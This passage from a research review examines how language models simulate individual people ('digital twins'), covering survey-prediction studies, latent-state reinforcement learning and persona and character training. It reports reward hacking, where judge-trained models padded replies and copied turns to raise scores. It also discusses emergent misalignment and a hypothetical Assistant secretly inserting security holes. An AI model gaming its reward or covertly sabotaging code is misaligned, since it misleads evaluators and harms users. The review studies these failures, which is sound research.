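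Both figures could describe the same set of twins, because matching the answers most people share raises accuracy but not correlation across people.

A high correlation can mislead too. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions, not across people. In the late-2026 results on personality, for example, twins given only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73, but their average error, 0.65 points on a five-point scale, was no smaller than the error from guessing the sample average for everyone.

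However, the choice of statistic can't explain every difference between the two studies. Park and colleagues' twins beat guessing the most common answer by ten points or more. For questions with ordered answers, the twins with both interview and survey data reached a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. This type of correlation tends to come out somewhat higher than the ordinary kind, but if it measures agreement within each question, as the method normally does, 0.64 is far above 0.20.

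Park and colleagues also repeated some of Peng and colleagues' tests. Twins given demographic facts matched a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and the actual person 61 per cent of the time, which is the first distortion again. Twins given interviews and surveys matched the person more often (73 per cent) than the generic simulation (64 per cent).

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference in results. When a survey twin predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, its prompt could include the person's view of sex between young teenagers. An interview about religion and family also contains much that is relevant to the GSS. A personality score or a numeracy test is much less relevant to whether somebody would share a given article. Park and colleagues suspect that once a model has information relevant to what it is predicting, further detail changes little.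 A twin may therefore score well or badly depending on how closely the test resembles its data.

### Data collected for other reasons

Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, the same household survey they used for their two prompt formats. It was not designed for building digital twins. They gave three open models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people, then tested how well the models predicted those people's answers to 183 other questions from the same year.

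Google's Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, at 78.8 per cent, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation across people, at 0.59. In one set-up, Qwen 3's accuracy rose from 65 or 66 per cent with no personal data to 76.2 per cent with all of it, a gain several times larger than Peng and colleagues found. Most of the gain was already present when the prompt included three-quarters of the available questions.

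Kinzinger and Hartmann calculated the correlation within each question, as Peng and colleagues did, so 0.59 and 0.197 are more comparable than most figures here. But Kinzinger and Hartmann picked their test questions at random from the same survey as the prompt. Only seven of these questions (3.8 per cent) were about attitudes, values or personality. Many more were about migration, housing and work, where one answer often limits another. For example, a model told that someone rents their flat can guess many of their answers about a mortgage. The study is therefore good evidence that a twin can fill in missing facts about a person's life, but weak evidence of how well it can model their values.

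All three models were more accurate with raw questions and answers than with a written summary when the prompt contained everything, though Gemma ranked people slightly better from the summary when it reasoned before answering.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built twins from Dutch panel members' answers from before 2023 and tested them on answers from 2023 onwards, with 500 people in each of two tasks. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

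When given no personal data, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of people's answers to the panel's regular questions on subjects such as work, health, religion and politics. Background facts raised this to 50.7 per cent, and adding a profile of the person and their most relevant earlier answers raised it to 53.1 per cent. The best result from any model was 53.6 per cent. Years of a person's answers therefore added only a few points, though Jia and colleagues required an exact match, which is stricter than the distance-based scores above, and people may have changed their minds in the meantime.

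The twins did better at reproducing the overall spread of answers, with the closest fit on stable matters such as family, religion, politics and values. But twins can produce the right number of people who favour a policy and still assign the view to the wrong individuals. When the researchers grouped respondents by similar answers, the twins mostly fell into groups unrelated to the real ones. They were most accurate on questions that nearly everyone answered alike and for people with common patterns of answers. If Maria holds an unusual combination of views, her twin would probably be among the less accurate ones.

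### Attitudes, traits and choices

The late-2026 results from Park and colleagues allow a comparison between what people say about themselves and what they do when money is at stake. Higher is better in the first row below, and lower is better in the other two:

| Test | Same guess for everyone | Twin with demographic facts | Twin with interview and survey | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
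| GSS answers matched | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits, average error (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Games for money, average error (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Adding two hours of interview and a long survey closed about two-thirds of the gap between simulations based only on demographics and people's consistency with their own answers on the General Social Survey. It closed half the gap on personality, but none on the games. The games included the dictator game, where a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, and others in which players gain by trusting or cooperating with each other. The gap on the games was small to begin with because people's own choices varied between sessions. But the simulations with interview and survey data also tracked individuals' choices less well than those based only on demographics,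 with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 against 0.56. The correlation between people's own choices in the two sessions was 0.90.

The twins differed from the real people partly because they acted more like players trying to earn as much as possible. After fine-tuning, the model instead contributed too much to the group. Its average error was lower mainly because it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

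Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values someone expresses but not whether they act on those values when they could lose money or reputation. If they are right, this seriously limits a twin of Maria. She might spend an hour explaining why donors deserve honesty, and the interview would still give the twin little basis for predicting whether she would report Daniel if doing so would end their friendship.

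Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same contrast between traits and choices with other models. They ran six open and commercial models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on the *Twin-2K-500* test. Average accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, about the same as the original 72 per cent. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on around half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. Correlations across questions within each person were much higher, as Park and colleagues also found.

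The people in the dataset had shown 16 known effects on judgement, and their simulated twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them, depending on the model. Twins on DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most and those on Gemma 4 the fewest, although both models are recent. One experiment tests whether an irrelevant number influences people's guess at how many countries Africa has. Twins on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases. In another experiment, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine. Zhang and Ma give the twins' refusal rate for five models, and it was at most 9.4 per cent in each.

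Zhang and Ma also varied which data the twins received before answering a Big Five personality questionnaire. Twins with all of a person's data did best, but those with only the items most relevant to personality did nearly as well. Demographic facts alone produced weak results. This fits the explanation that the relevance of the data matters more than its volume. The twins also tended to guess too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high ones. Any cautious forecast does this to some extent, so it isn't necessarily a fault in prediction, but a twin answering for someone with strong commitments would make that person seem milder than they are.

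Predicting attitudes well is not quite the same as predicting values well. A GSS question about premarital sex records a person's stance, but several values could lie behind it. In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins did relatively well on cognitive skills, personality, conflict and helping others. They did worse on politics and on questions where one answer makes a person look good, and they were more likely than people to pick that answer. Schwartz designed his questionnaire to account for a similar tendency in people, who like to say that values matter to them. A twin that exaggerates this tendency would be least reliable on the questions that reveal what a person is willing to give up.

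Newer models have not removed these problems. Park and colleagues used one of the strongest models available for their late-2026 results, but the twins given interviews and surveys still varied less than people did. They also exaggerated the effects of the five published experiments, typically by a factor of 4.9. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) includes Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 as comparisons, and they correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups more than 80 per cent of the time. That study used no records of individuals, so it doesn't test whether such models can simulate a particular person.

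### What is missing for chat logs

No published study appears to have built one set of twins from people's chat logs and another from interviews with the same people, then compared how well the two sets predict. The nearest equivalent to a chat log in this line of research is the posting history that Du and colleagues put in their prompts. They ask the model to study a user's "personality, tone, vocabulary, and style" and write the user's next reply. That list does not include values, and Du and colleagues had no interviews with the same users.

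Without such a comparison, the interview results give some reason for both hope and caution. Ten years of messages contain far more words than a two-hour interview, and twins kept most of their accuracy with only a fifth of the transcript. However, the researchers removed passages at random, so the rest still covered many parts of the person's life. A log can leave out whole subjects. Maria may have written thousands of messages about lifts and dinner and none about religion or money. The interviewer asked everyone about the same broad range of subjects and followed up on vague answers.

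In the chat study by Yun and colleagues, stand-ins given 19 questionnaire scores seemed almost as much like the participants as stand-ins given notes on a month of conversation. But the participants judged the resemblance themselves, and nobody checked the stand-ins against answers the participants had given independently. A developer could interview Maria for two hours, build one twin from the transcript and another from her log, and test both on questions she had already answered twice. Some of those questions would need to require her to actually give something up, because even the interview twins failed on questions of that kind.

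## Reinforcement learning on what lies behind the words

Fine-tuning a model on Maria's messages treats every token alike, so her style outweighs her values. Several research groups have tried to change this by having the model write a latent state before it writes her next message. The latent state describes the belief, goal, emotion, value or stance that probably lies behind the message.

Before answering the question about Daniel, for example, the model might write "she wants to protect the donors but give him a chance to repay", followed by "ugh. I'd talk to him first". Maria's log contains only the second part, so the developer has no correct latent states to train on and needs another way to tell good ones from bad ones. The developer could reward a state that makes Maria's real message more probable, or have a second language model, called a judge, score how well the state fits what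 she wrote. Studies of these two rewards have reached nearly opposite conclusions about which one works.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the real words

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared both kinds of reward. In its notation, x is the conversation so far, y is the real reply, and z is the reasoning that the model writes in between. This reasoning can be any text that helps, and it need not be about values or beliefs.

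The model may reason differently each time it runs. Its overall probability for y is therefore an average over all the reasoning it might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each piece:

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\,p(y \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

The symbol E stands for the average. As in ordinary fine-tuning, the aim is to raise the logarithm of this probability, but training on it directly is unstable. Gandhi and colleagues raise the average of the logarithms instead, which can never be larger than the logarithm of the average:

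$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The logarithm of a probability falls steeply as the probability approaches zero, so low probabilities pull the right-hand side down more than high ones lift it. Suppose the model reasons half the time that Maria cares about the donors, which gives her real reply a probability of 0.8, and half the time that she is protecting herself, which gives it 0.2. The overall probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 are −0.22 and −1.61, which average −0.92. Training raises this average, and the logarithm of the overall probability can't be below it.

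The two sides are equal only when every piece of reasoning makes the reply equally probable. Across many conversations in which Maria's motive is unclear, training on the bound therefore favours reasoning that weighs both motives over reasoning that assumes one.

For each conversation, the model writes 16 pieces of reasoning. Training makes the real reply more probable after each of them, much as ordinary fine-tuning would. It also uses reinforcement learning, with the log-probability of the real reply as the reward, to make the model more likely to repeat reasoning that earned an above-average reward.

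Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chatbot with 3 billion weights, on DailyDialog, a collection of short two-person conversations that people wrote to resemble everyday talk. Its 11,118 training dialogues gave 76,052 examples. For the judge's reward, the same model scored each reply on how similar it was to the real reply and how much of the real reply's information it included. Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real replies, without knowing which were real, and picked the more appropriate reply in each pair.

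| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood reward, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | never |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | never |

Log-probabilities closer to zero are better, and 50 per cent in the last column would mean that the annotators liked the model's replies as much as the real ones. Reasoning improved the log-probability by 0.48 over plain fine-tuning, a large gain. The annotators' preferences moved by only 2.5 percentage points, about five judgements out of 200, which is no evidence that reasoning made the replies better.

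A reply can also be appropriate without being the one the person gave. In one test conversation, someone's cat has run away and she still hopes it will return. The real reply was "I hope she does", followed by a question about getting another pet. The model trained with reasoning offered sympathy and added that it had a cat too. That is a natural reply, but a twin that gave it for Maria would be making up a fact about her.

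Training with the judge's reward failed. The judge's scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2 for the model without reasoning and 1.8 for the model with it, but the replies became less and less like human ones. This is reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. The models wrote very long replies, repeated earlier turns word for word, asked needless questions, and listed several possible replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the models learned others.

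The figure of −10.2 may exaggerate the damage. Once a model's reasoning has led to one reply, the model will give the real reply very little probability, even if different reasoning would have led to it. If Gandhi and colleagues scored real replies after a single piece of reasoning, as their training method does, the figure would be lower than the model's overall log-probability. But the annotators never preferred these models' replies, and that result doesn't depend on how the log-probabilities were calculated.

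### Rewarding states that match the person's reply

Wu and colleagues also used a judge to train HumanLM, and found that it did much better than fine-tuning. The main difference is that the judge scores the latent states as well as the reply. HumanLM learns to describe six of them:

| State | What the model describes | A possible answer for Maria's reply about Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | People who get away with padding invoices carry on doing it |
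| Goal | What the person is trying to do with the reply | Answer honestly without condemning Daniel |
| Value | What matters, or should come first | Donors' money should go where the charity promised |
| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with a named target | Supports reporting Daniel, after a warning |
| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Mild dismay at what Daniel did |
| Communication | Tone and structure | Informal and blunt, in short clauses |

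The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, is given the real reply and lists one to three key points in it about the state in question. It scores the model's description from 0 to 1 on each point, averages the scores, and subtracts a penalty for unsupported or conflicting additions. For Maria's stance, the key points might be that she would talk to Daniel first and that she would report him if he didn't repay the money. A description in which she reports him at once might get 0 for the first point and 0.8 for the second, an average of 0.4. A penalty of 0.1 for the missing patience would lower the result to 0.3.

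Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns scores into training signals by comparing several attempts at the same task. For example, HumanLM might write four descriptions of Maria's stance, which the judge scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The mean score is 0.5, so their advantages are +0.4, 0, −0.2 and −0.2. GRPO usually then divides these by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the first description more probable and the last two less probable, and the second has no effect. If all four had scored 0.3, their advantages would all have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from them.

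Scoring states separately helps because a single score for a whole reply is ambiguous. One reply might have Maria's stance but the wrong emotion, and another the reverse, yet both could score 0.5, which wouldn't show the model which part to keep. Wu and colleagues found that when a model was trained only on whole-reply scores, how well its states matched barely changed during training, whereas HumanLM explored a wider range and ended up with better replies.

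They tested it on a benchmark of about 26,000 users and 216,000 responses. These were comments on news videos, book reviews, replies in the Reddit forum about personal disputes, responses to political blogs, chats with ChatGPT, and emails from Enron, a US energy company. For everything except the chats, a language model had summarised up to 20 of each user's earliest responses into a profile that included 8 to 12 phrases about their values. HumanLM therefore received a list of the person's likely values and had to work out which ones mattered in a new situation.

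All the models below started from Qwen3-8B. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them out of 100 with similar instructions. The last column is the average of the value scores across the six collections.

| Training | Reply score | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 23.0 |
| None, with reasoning | 8.4 | 21.6 |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | 6.5 | 17.0 |
| Fine-tuning on invented reasoning and real replies | 8.6 | 21.7 |
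| GRPO on the reply score | 10.3 | 23.8 |
| GRPO on the reply score, with reasoning | 10.4 | 25.7 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 | 27.5 |

HumanLM's reply score of 13.2 out of 100 is more than a quarter higher than that of standard reinforcement learning, but still very low. It scored lowest on the two collections that most resemble Maria's log, with 6.1 for the chats and 6.7 for the emails, compared with 25.6 for the Reddit forum. Its advantage on values is smaller and less consistent than its advantage on replies. Another method matched or beat its value score in three of the six collections.

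Some of the value score probably comes from predicting what anyone would care about. On the Reddit forum, the untrained model already scored 36.2 for values, and HumanLM raised this to 46.9. Replies there often appeal to respect, honesty or personal boundaries, so a model could score points without any information about the person who wrote them. A baseline that used another user's profile would have shown how much the right profile mattered, but none was included.

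Wu and colleagues also tested HumanLM with 111 people, who first answered questions about their values and manner of speaking. Each person wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated replies for similarity to their own. HumanLM's reply was the closest for 41.4 per cent of them, compared with 30.6 per cent for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9 per cent for the one trained only on reply scores. About 69 per cent called HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to theirs. (A separate figure of 76.6 per cent is the share who found its replies natural.)

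This is better evidence than the judge's scores, because the people being simulated did the rating. However, each model would have come closest about a third of the time by chance, so 41.4 per cent is a modest lead. The number of participants is also unclear. The abstract on the conference's website gives 37, a third of the 111 in the full paper, and the study's instructions allow for people who had done the task before. If some people took part several times, the lead is less certain than the reported significance tests suggest.

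### Why the two studies disagree

Fine-tuning on real replies roughly halved the loss in Gandhi and colleagues' study, but lowered the reply score by almost a third in Wu and colleagues' study. Judge-based training produced the worst models in one study and the best in the other.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of real replies, so it should do well on that measure. Training on a judge's instructions should raise scores from another judge that follows nearly the same instructions. Wu and colleagues did not measure log-probability, on which fine-tuning might have done best.

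*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of result on the same models, which makes it a useful check. The models simulated people talking to a chatbot, as in Naous's earlier study of WildChat conversations, but this time they first wrote a latent state describing what the user thought of the chatbot's last answer. It had five parts: a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot had followed the instruction, whether the user would criticise or praise it, and a short summary of the feedback.

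Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 238,636 such states for real conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the states and messages together, without reinforcement learning at this stage. The criticism score in the table is Gemini's judgment of how well a model's complaints matched the points where real users complained. Higher criticism scores and lower perplexity are better.

| Model size (billion weights) | Perplexity, messages only | Perplexity, with states | Criticism score, messages only | Criticism score, with states |
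|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.05 | 3.65 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| 12 | 3.33 | 3.13 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| 27 | 3.30 | 3.11 | 73.8 | 69.9 |

Whether latent states helped depended on the measure. At every model size, they made the real words more predictable but made the timing of complaints slightly worse. The contents of the state also mattered. When the 12-billion-parameter model wrote only a rating, its criticism score rose to 76.4, above the score for plain fine-tuning, but its perplexity worsened to 3.63.

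The choice of measure can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because people also rated the replies in both. Gandhi and colleagues' annotators rejected every reply from the judge-trained models, whereas Wu and colleagues' participants liked HumanLM's best. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wu and colleagues' participants never saw replies from a fine-tuned model, and it's unknown whether they would have preferred HumanLM to one. They also ranked the model trained only on reply scores no higher than the untrained one. Both studies therefore suggest that rewarding a judge's opinion of the whole reply helps little and may do harm.

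The judge is the most likely cause of the remaining difference, between no help and total collapse. Gandhi and colleagues' judge was a small model identical to the one being trained, and half of its score depended on whether a reply included all the information in the real one, which encourages length. GPT-5 mini is a much stronger model, and its instructions countered two of the tricks that the small judge had rewarded, by penalising excess length and giving zero to replies that merely copied the conversation. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which they couldn't afford to use for training. They did not train against a stronger judge, so this explanation is untested, and their failed attempts to block the tricks suggest that a better rubric alone might not have been enough.

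The kind of conversation probably explains why fine-tuning did well in one study and badly in the other. The speakers in DailyDialog are identified only as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", so a model doesn't have to imitate a particular person, and most of the task is learning how people generally talk. In a Reddit dispute, a fluent reply fails if it takes the wrong side. Wu and colleagues saw this in their fine-tuned models, which copied users' tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion.

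The chat collection in their benchmark has no user profiles, so it offers a partial test of whether training helps when there is no particular person to represent. Averaged over the six states, the untrained model scored 7.6 and the fine-tuned one 9.9, so fine-tuning helped. Standard GRPO scored 11.4 and HumanLM 10.8, so training with the judge's reward helped even more. The test is imperfect, because the training and test messages came from different parts of the same conversations.

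A study of real people's behaviour gives similar evidence about fine-tuning. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) predicted what users of a Chinese short-video platform would do next, such as like a video, respond to an advertisement or write to customer service. Before stating each decision, a larger model wrote out its reasoning about the user's profile, recent mood and interests, the relevance of the content, and whether the decision was deliberate or random. The researchers kept 9,881 examples in which this reasoning led to the right answer and fine-tuned small models on them.

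Fine-tuning on the answers alone raised Qwen3-8B's score from 30.8 to only 31.6, while including the structured reasoning raised it to 41.4. Most of the score came from comparing predictions with recorded actions such as likes and viewing time, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gain. The step about the user's recent state seems to have mattered most for yes-or-no actions, where removing it lowered a smaller model's score from 28.8 to 19.7. These results support inferring a person's state before predicting what they do, but Chen and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so the results don't show which reward works best.

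Model size is a less convincing explanation. Gandhi and colleagues' model had 3 billion weights and HumanLM has 8 billion. But Naous and colleagues' results pointed in the same direction from 4 to 27 billion weights, and Chen and colleagues' method helped at every size from 0.6 to 8 billion. Neither study varied the size of a model trained on a judge's reward, so a small model may still be more prone to reward hacking.

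### Whether an inferred value belongs to the speaker

The judge scores HumanLM's value states using only the reply and the conversation around it, so a high-scoring state may not match the person's actual values. If Maria writes "yes, I'd report him", the judge might list fairness to donors as the key point. A state saying she wanted to protect herself because she had signed the accounts would then score close to zero, even if that was her real motive. With enough of this training, the model would learn to attribute to Maria whatever the judge usually infers from messages like hers.

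The judge's reading could also be wrong in ways that another judge wouldn't reveal. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro ranked the models in the same order as Claude Haiku on the political blogs. This supports the ranking, but two language models can agree on a plausible motive that the writer never had. Human readers in Epstein and colleagues' study hardly agreed on the values in a single post. When Gandhi and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with human raters on 50 replies, its scores for whether a reply matched the speaker's intention correlated with theirs at only 0.34, so Gandhi and colleagues dropped intention from their reward.

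Rewarding the model for the likelihood it assigns to the real words avoids relying on the judge's taste, but it would reward reasoning about Maria's style far more often than reasoning about her values. Gandhi and colleagues suggest applying their method to one person's conversations, which they expect to capture the person's habits of communication, knowledge and intent. They have not yet tried this, and the method would not favour the right value when two values fit Maria's log equally well.

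When Chen and colleagues' teacher model explained yes-or-no actions, it had to predict them without seeing what the user did. For written messages, it saw the real message and had to produce reasoning that led to it. A model that already knows the answer can supply a reason for almost anything, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach risks rationalisation after the fact. They also acknowledge that the reasoning is not direct evidence of what users were thinking. Their model's score on written messages rose from 41.4 with answer-only training to 52.5, which shows that such reasoning can be useful, but the improvement doesn't establish that the reasoning is true.

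Labels based on a whole conversation can also partly record what the other person did, a problem that Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) call look-ahead bias in *Controllable User Simulation*. Suppose a language model reads a conversation in which Daniel apologises and Maria forgives him, and labels her "forgiving". A twin trained with that label may forgive Daniel even when he refuses to apologise. In the paper's example, a sales agent recommends the right product half the time, and 50 per cent of customers buy. If the agent always recommended the right product, 80 per cent of real customers would buy, but a simulator trained on labels from the original conversations would still predict 50 per cent.

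They recommend using only traits fixed before the conversation, or inferring a new state at each turn from the conversation so far. HumanLM largely does this, since its profiles come from earlier responses and it generates its states before the reply. That makes it less likely to confuse Maria's values with Daniel's behaviour, though it could still get both wrong.

Researchers can check a latent state against what people report. Naous and colleagues compared their models' ratings with those of real users in 909 conversations about mathematics and writing documents. The 12-billion-weight model's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the users' own, compared with 0.30 for a standard chatbot of the same size prompted to act as a user. At 27 billion weights, the advantage was too small to be statistically significant. Although the training labels came from Gemini, the smaller model had learned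 something that matched real users' opinions. However, satisfaction with an answer is much easier to report than a value.

A similar check on HumanLM's values should be feasible, because participants in Wu and colleagues' study wrote at least ten words about the value behind their own reply, but the paper reports results for overall similarity and human-likeness. Encouragingly, some participants commented that HumanLM tended to pick up the main considerations behind their position. However, they had described their values beforehand, and the model's prompt included a summary of those descriptions.

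The benchmark *HugAgent* comes closer to testing the reasoning itself. It collects data from people thinking aloud and tests whether a model can predict both how a particular person will respond to an unfamiliar situation and how their reasoning will develop. The models tested so far have persistently fallen short. Thinking aloud isn't a perfect record of thought either, but it provides evidence from the person that a judge reading one reply doesn't have.

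The difference matters more when developers use inferred states to train other systems. Naous and colleagues trained an assistant with reinforcement learning on their simulated users' ratings. It did about as well as one trained on an external judge's scores, using less than half the computation. But if Maria's simulated ratings were wrong, an assistant trained this way would learn to satisfy preferences she doesn't have. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid inferring states by inventing the user, so the assistant's teacher is given exactly what the simulated person believes and wants. They describe these states as control variables, "not measurements of a real user's mental state".

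## How a model comes to have a consistent character

A model can have consistency (steadiness across contexts) without fidelity (likeness to a particular individual), or the reverse. For example, an invented user like those in *Mind2Dialogue* can keep the same beliefs and goals through every conversation without resembling any real person.

A twin that always reported friends who padded invoices, no matter who asked or how they phrased the question, would be consistent, but it would be wrong about Maria if she usually covers for her friends. People are also not very consistent themselves. Maria might text her sister that she is going to report Daniel, then text Daniel that he has nothing to worry about. A twin that generated both messages would be inconsistent but faithful to her.

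Much of the research on giving models a stable character concerns chatbots, which don't have to match a real person. This research helps explain where consistency comes from, but a developer who uses its methods to build Maria's twin has to check separately that the twin is faithful to her.

### One model, many speakers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text by an enormous number of different people. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation, describes the result as a "mixture of voices". Kang writes the probability of a human utterance u in context c as an average over everything the context leaves open about the speaker, z:

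$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Suppose a message about Daniel is equally likely to come from a strict accountant, who would report him 90 per cent of the time, or an old friend, who would report him 20 per cent of the time. A good predictor would assign a 55 per cent probability to reporting. If the next line is "I've known him since school", the probability that the writer is the friend might rise to 80 per cent, which would lower the probability of reporting to 34 per cent.

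A model that has only been pretrained has no settled character. It will continue a sermon as a preacher and a ransom note as a kidnapper. To do that well, it needs some representation of what each speaker knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

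### The persona selection model

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot through post-training, which uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on dialogues between a user and an assistant. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already portray. They call this character the Assistant, and think its traits explain most of what a chatbot does. They credit the idea to several earlier writers.

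The theory predicts that each training example makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give that reply. This would explain a surprising result called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code then expresses a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code.

Bayes' rule roughly shows why. A model might start by giving 99 per cent probability to an honest Assistant and 1 per cent to a malicious one. If the honest character would secretly add a security hole to a user's program once in a thousand requests, and the malicious one half the time, a single example moves the odds to about 5 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. (The numbers are invented, and real training moves in much smaller steps.) But if the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would probably supply it, so the example favours neither. Adding such a request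 to the training prompts does prevent the wider change.

Marks and colleagues cite further evidence from Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity inside models that separates the Assistant from other characters. The pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the activity typical of the Assistant, and the model then behaved less like an assistant.

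How much the theory leaves out is an open question, and Marks and colleagues describe several rival views. In one, the underlying model is an alien creature (a "shoggoth", after a monster in horror fiction) that plays the Assistant for its own ends. In the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. In an intermediate view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, although no single character has that aim.

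The theory is also hard to refute. When a chatbot describes "our ancestors" craving sugar, Marks and colleagues count it as evidence of a human-like character. When Claude Haiku 4.5 writes that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then that it is correct, they suggest that the model tried and failed to portray a coherent character. They may be right, but because the theory can explain both kinds of behaviour, neither supports it as strongly. They accept that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would be evidence against the theory.

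The blog post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true but argues that it explains little about how current models reason. A model can solve a problem by generating an answer, writing "wait", generating another and choosing the best. Its character may affect which answers it generates and which one it chooses, but the search itself has nothing to do with character.

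### Training a character on purpose

Anthropic has trained models on written principles since 2022, and according to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, it made character an explicit part of training in 2024. Companies disclose few details of how they train character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method in *Open Character Training* and tried it on three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They gave each model 11 characters in turn, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones.

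The method starts with a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model answers a set of prompts with the constitution provided, and the model being trained answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the second model to make the larger model's answers more probable relative to its own. DPO serves much the same purpose as reinforcement learning, but it uses fixed pairs of answers and needs no separate scorer.

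Next, the partly trained model writes 10,000 texts about itself in reply to prompts, such as a request for a biography covering its beliefs and values. It also writes 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. Fine-tuning on all of this text strengthens the character and adds details that aren't in the constitution. For example, a Llama model with a relaxed character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

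To see how firmly each character held, Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question in its ordinary voice, then had the trained model continue after the prompt "Tell me more". A separate classifier tried to identify the character from the continuation. The scores below combine how often its labels were right with how many examples of each character it found, and 1 is perfect:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
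|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and the model's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Models trained to have a character also kept it when told to drop any role-play and answer naturally, whereas models given a character by a prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant.

In another test, the models repeatedly chose which of two traits to display, with each pair drawn from a list of about 150. Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the "loving" constitution, the average was 0.87, so models that started with different habits ended up with much the same character. The model that judged which trait was on display had also written the example answers for training, which may have inflated the results. Maiya and colleagues recommend checking the results with human raters.

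A developer could follow the same steps with ten statements about Maria and would probably get a twin that stayed in character. The weak point would be the texts the model writes about itself. Any detail that suits a relaxed assistant is acceptable because the character is invented, but a model elaborating on Maria might wrongly add that she distrusts the police or would forgive anyone who apologised. Training would then make the twin repeat the error reliably.

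### Rewarding consistency within a conversation

Long conversations put more strain on a character than single questions do. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, point out that simulated patients with depression often recover after a few kind words from a simulated therapist. Simulated students also drop their preferred way of learning when a teacher suggests another. They measured such failures in three ways:

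$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

J is a language-model judge that gives 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if not. P is the written description of the persona, and r_t is the t-th of its T replies. For the last measure, the judge compares a_k, the answer to the k-th of K questions about the persona, with the answer the conversation so far would suggest.

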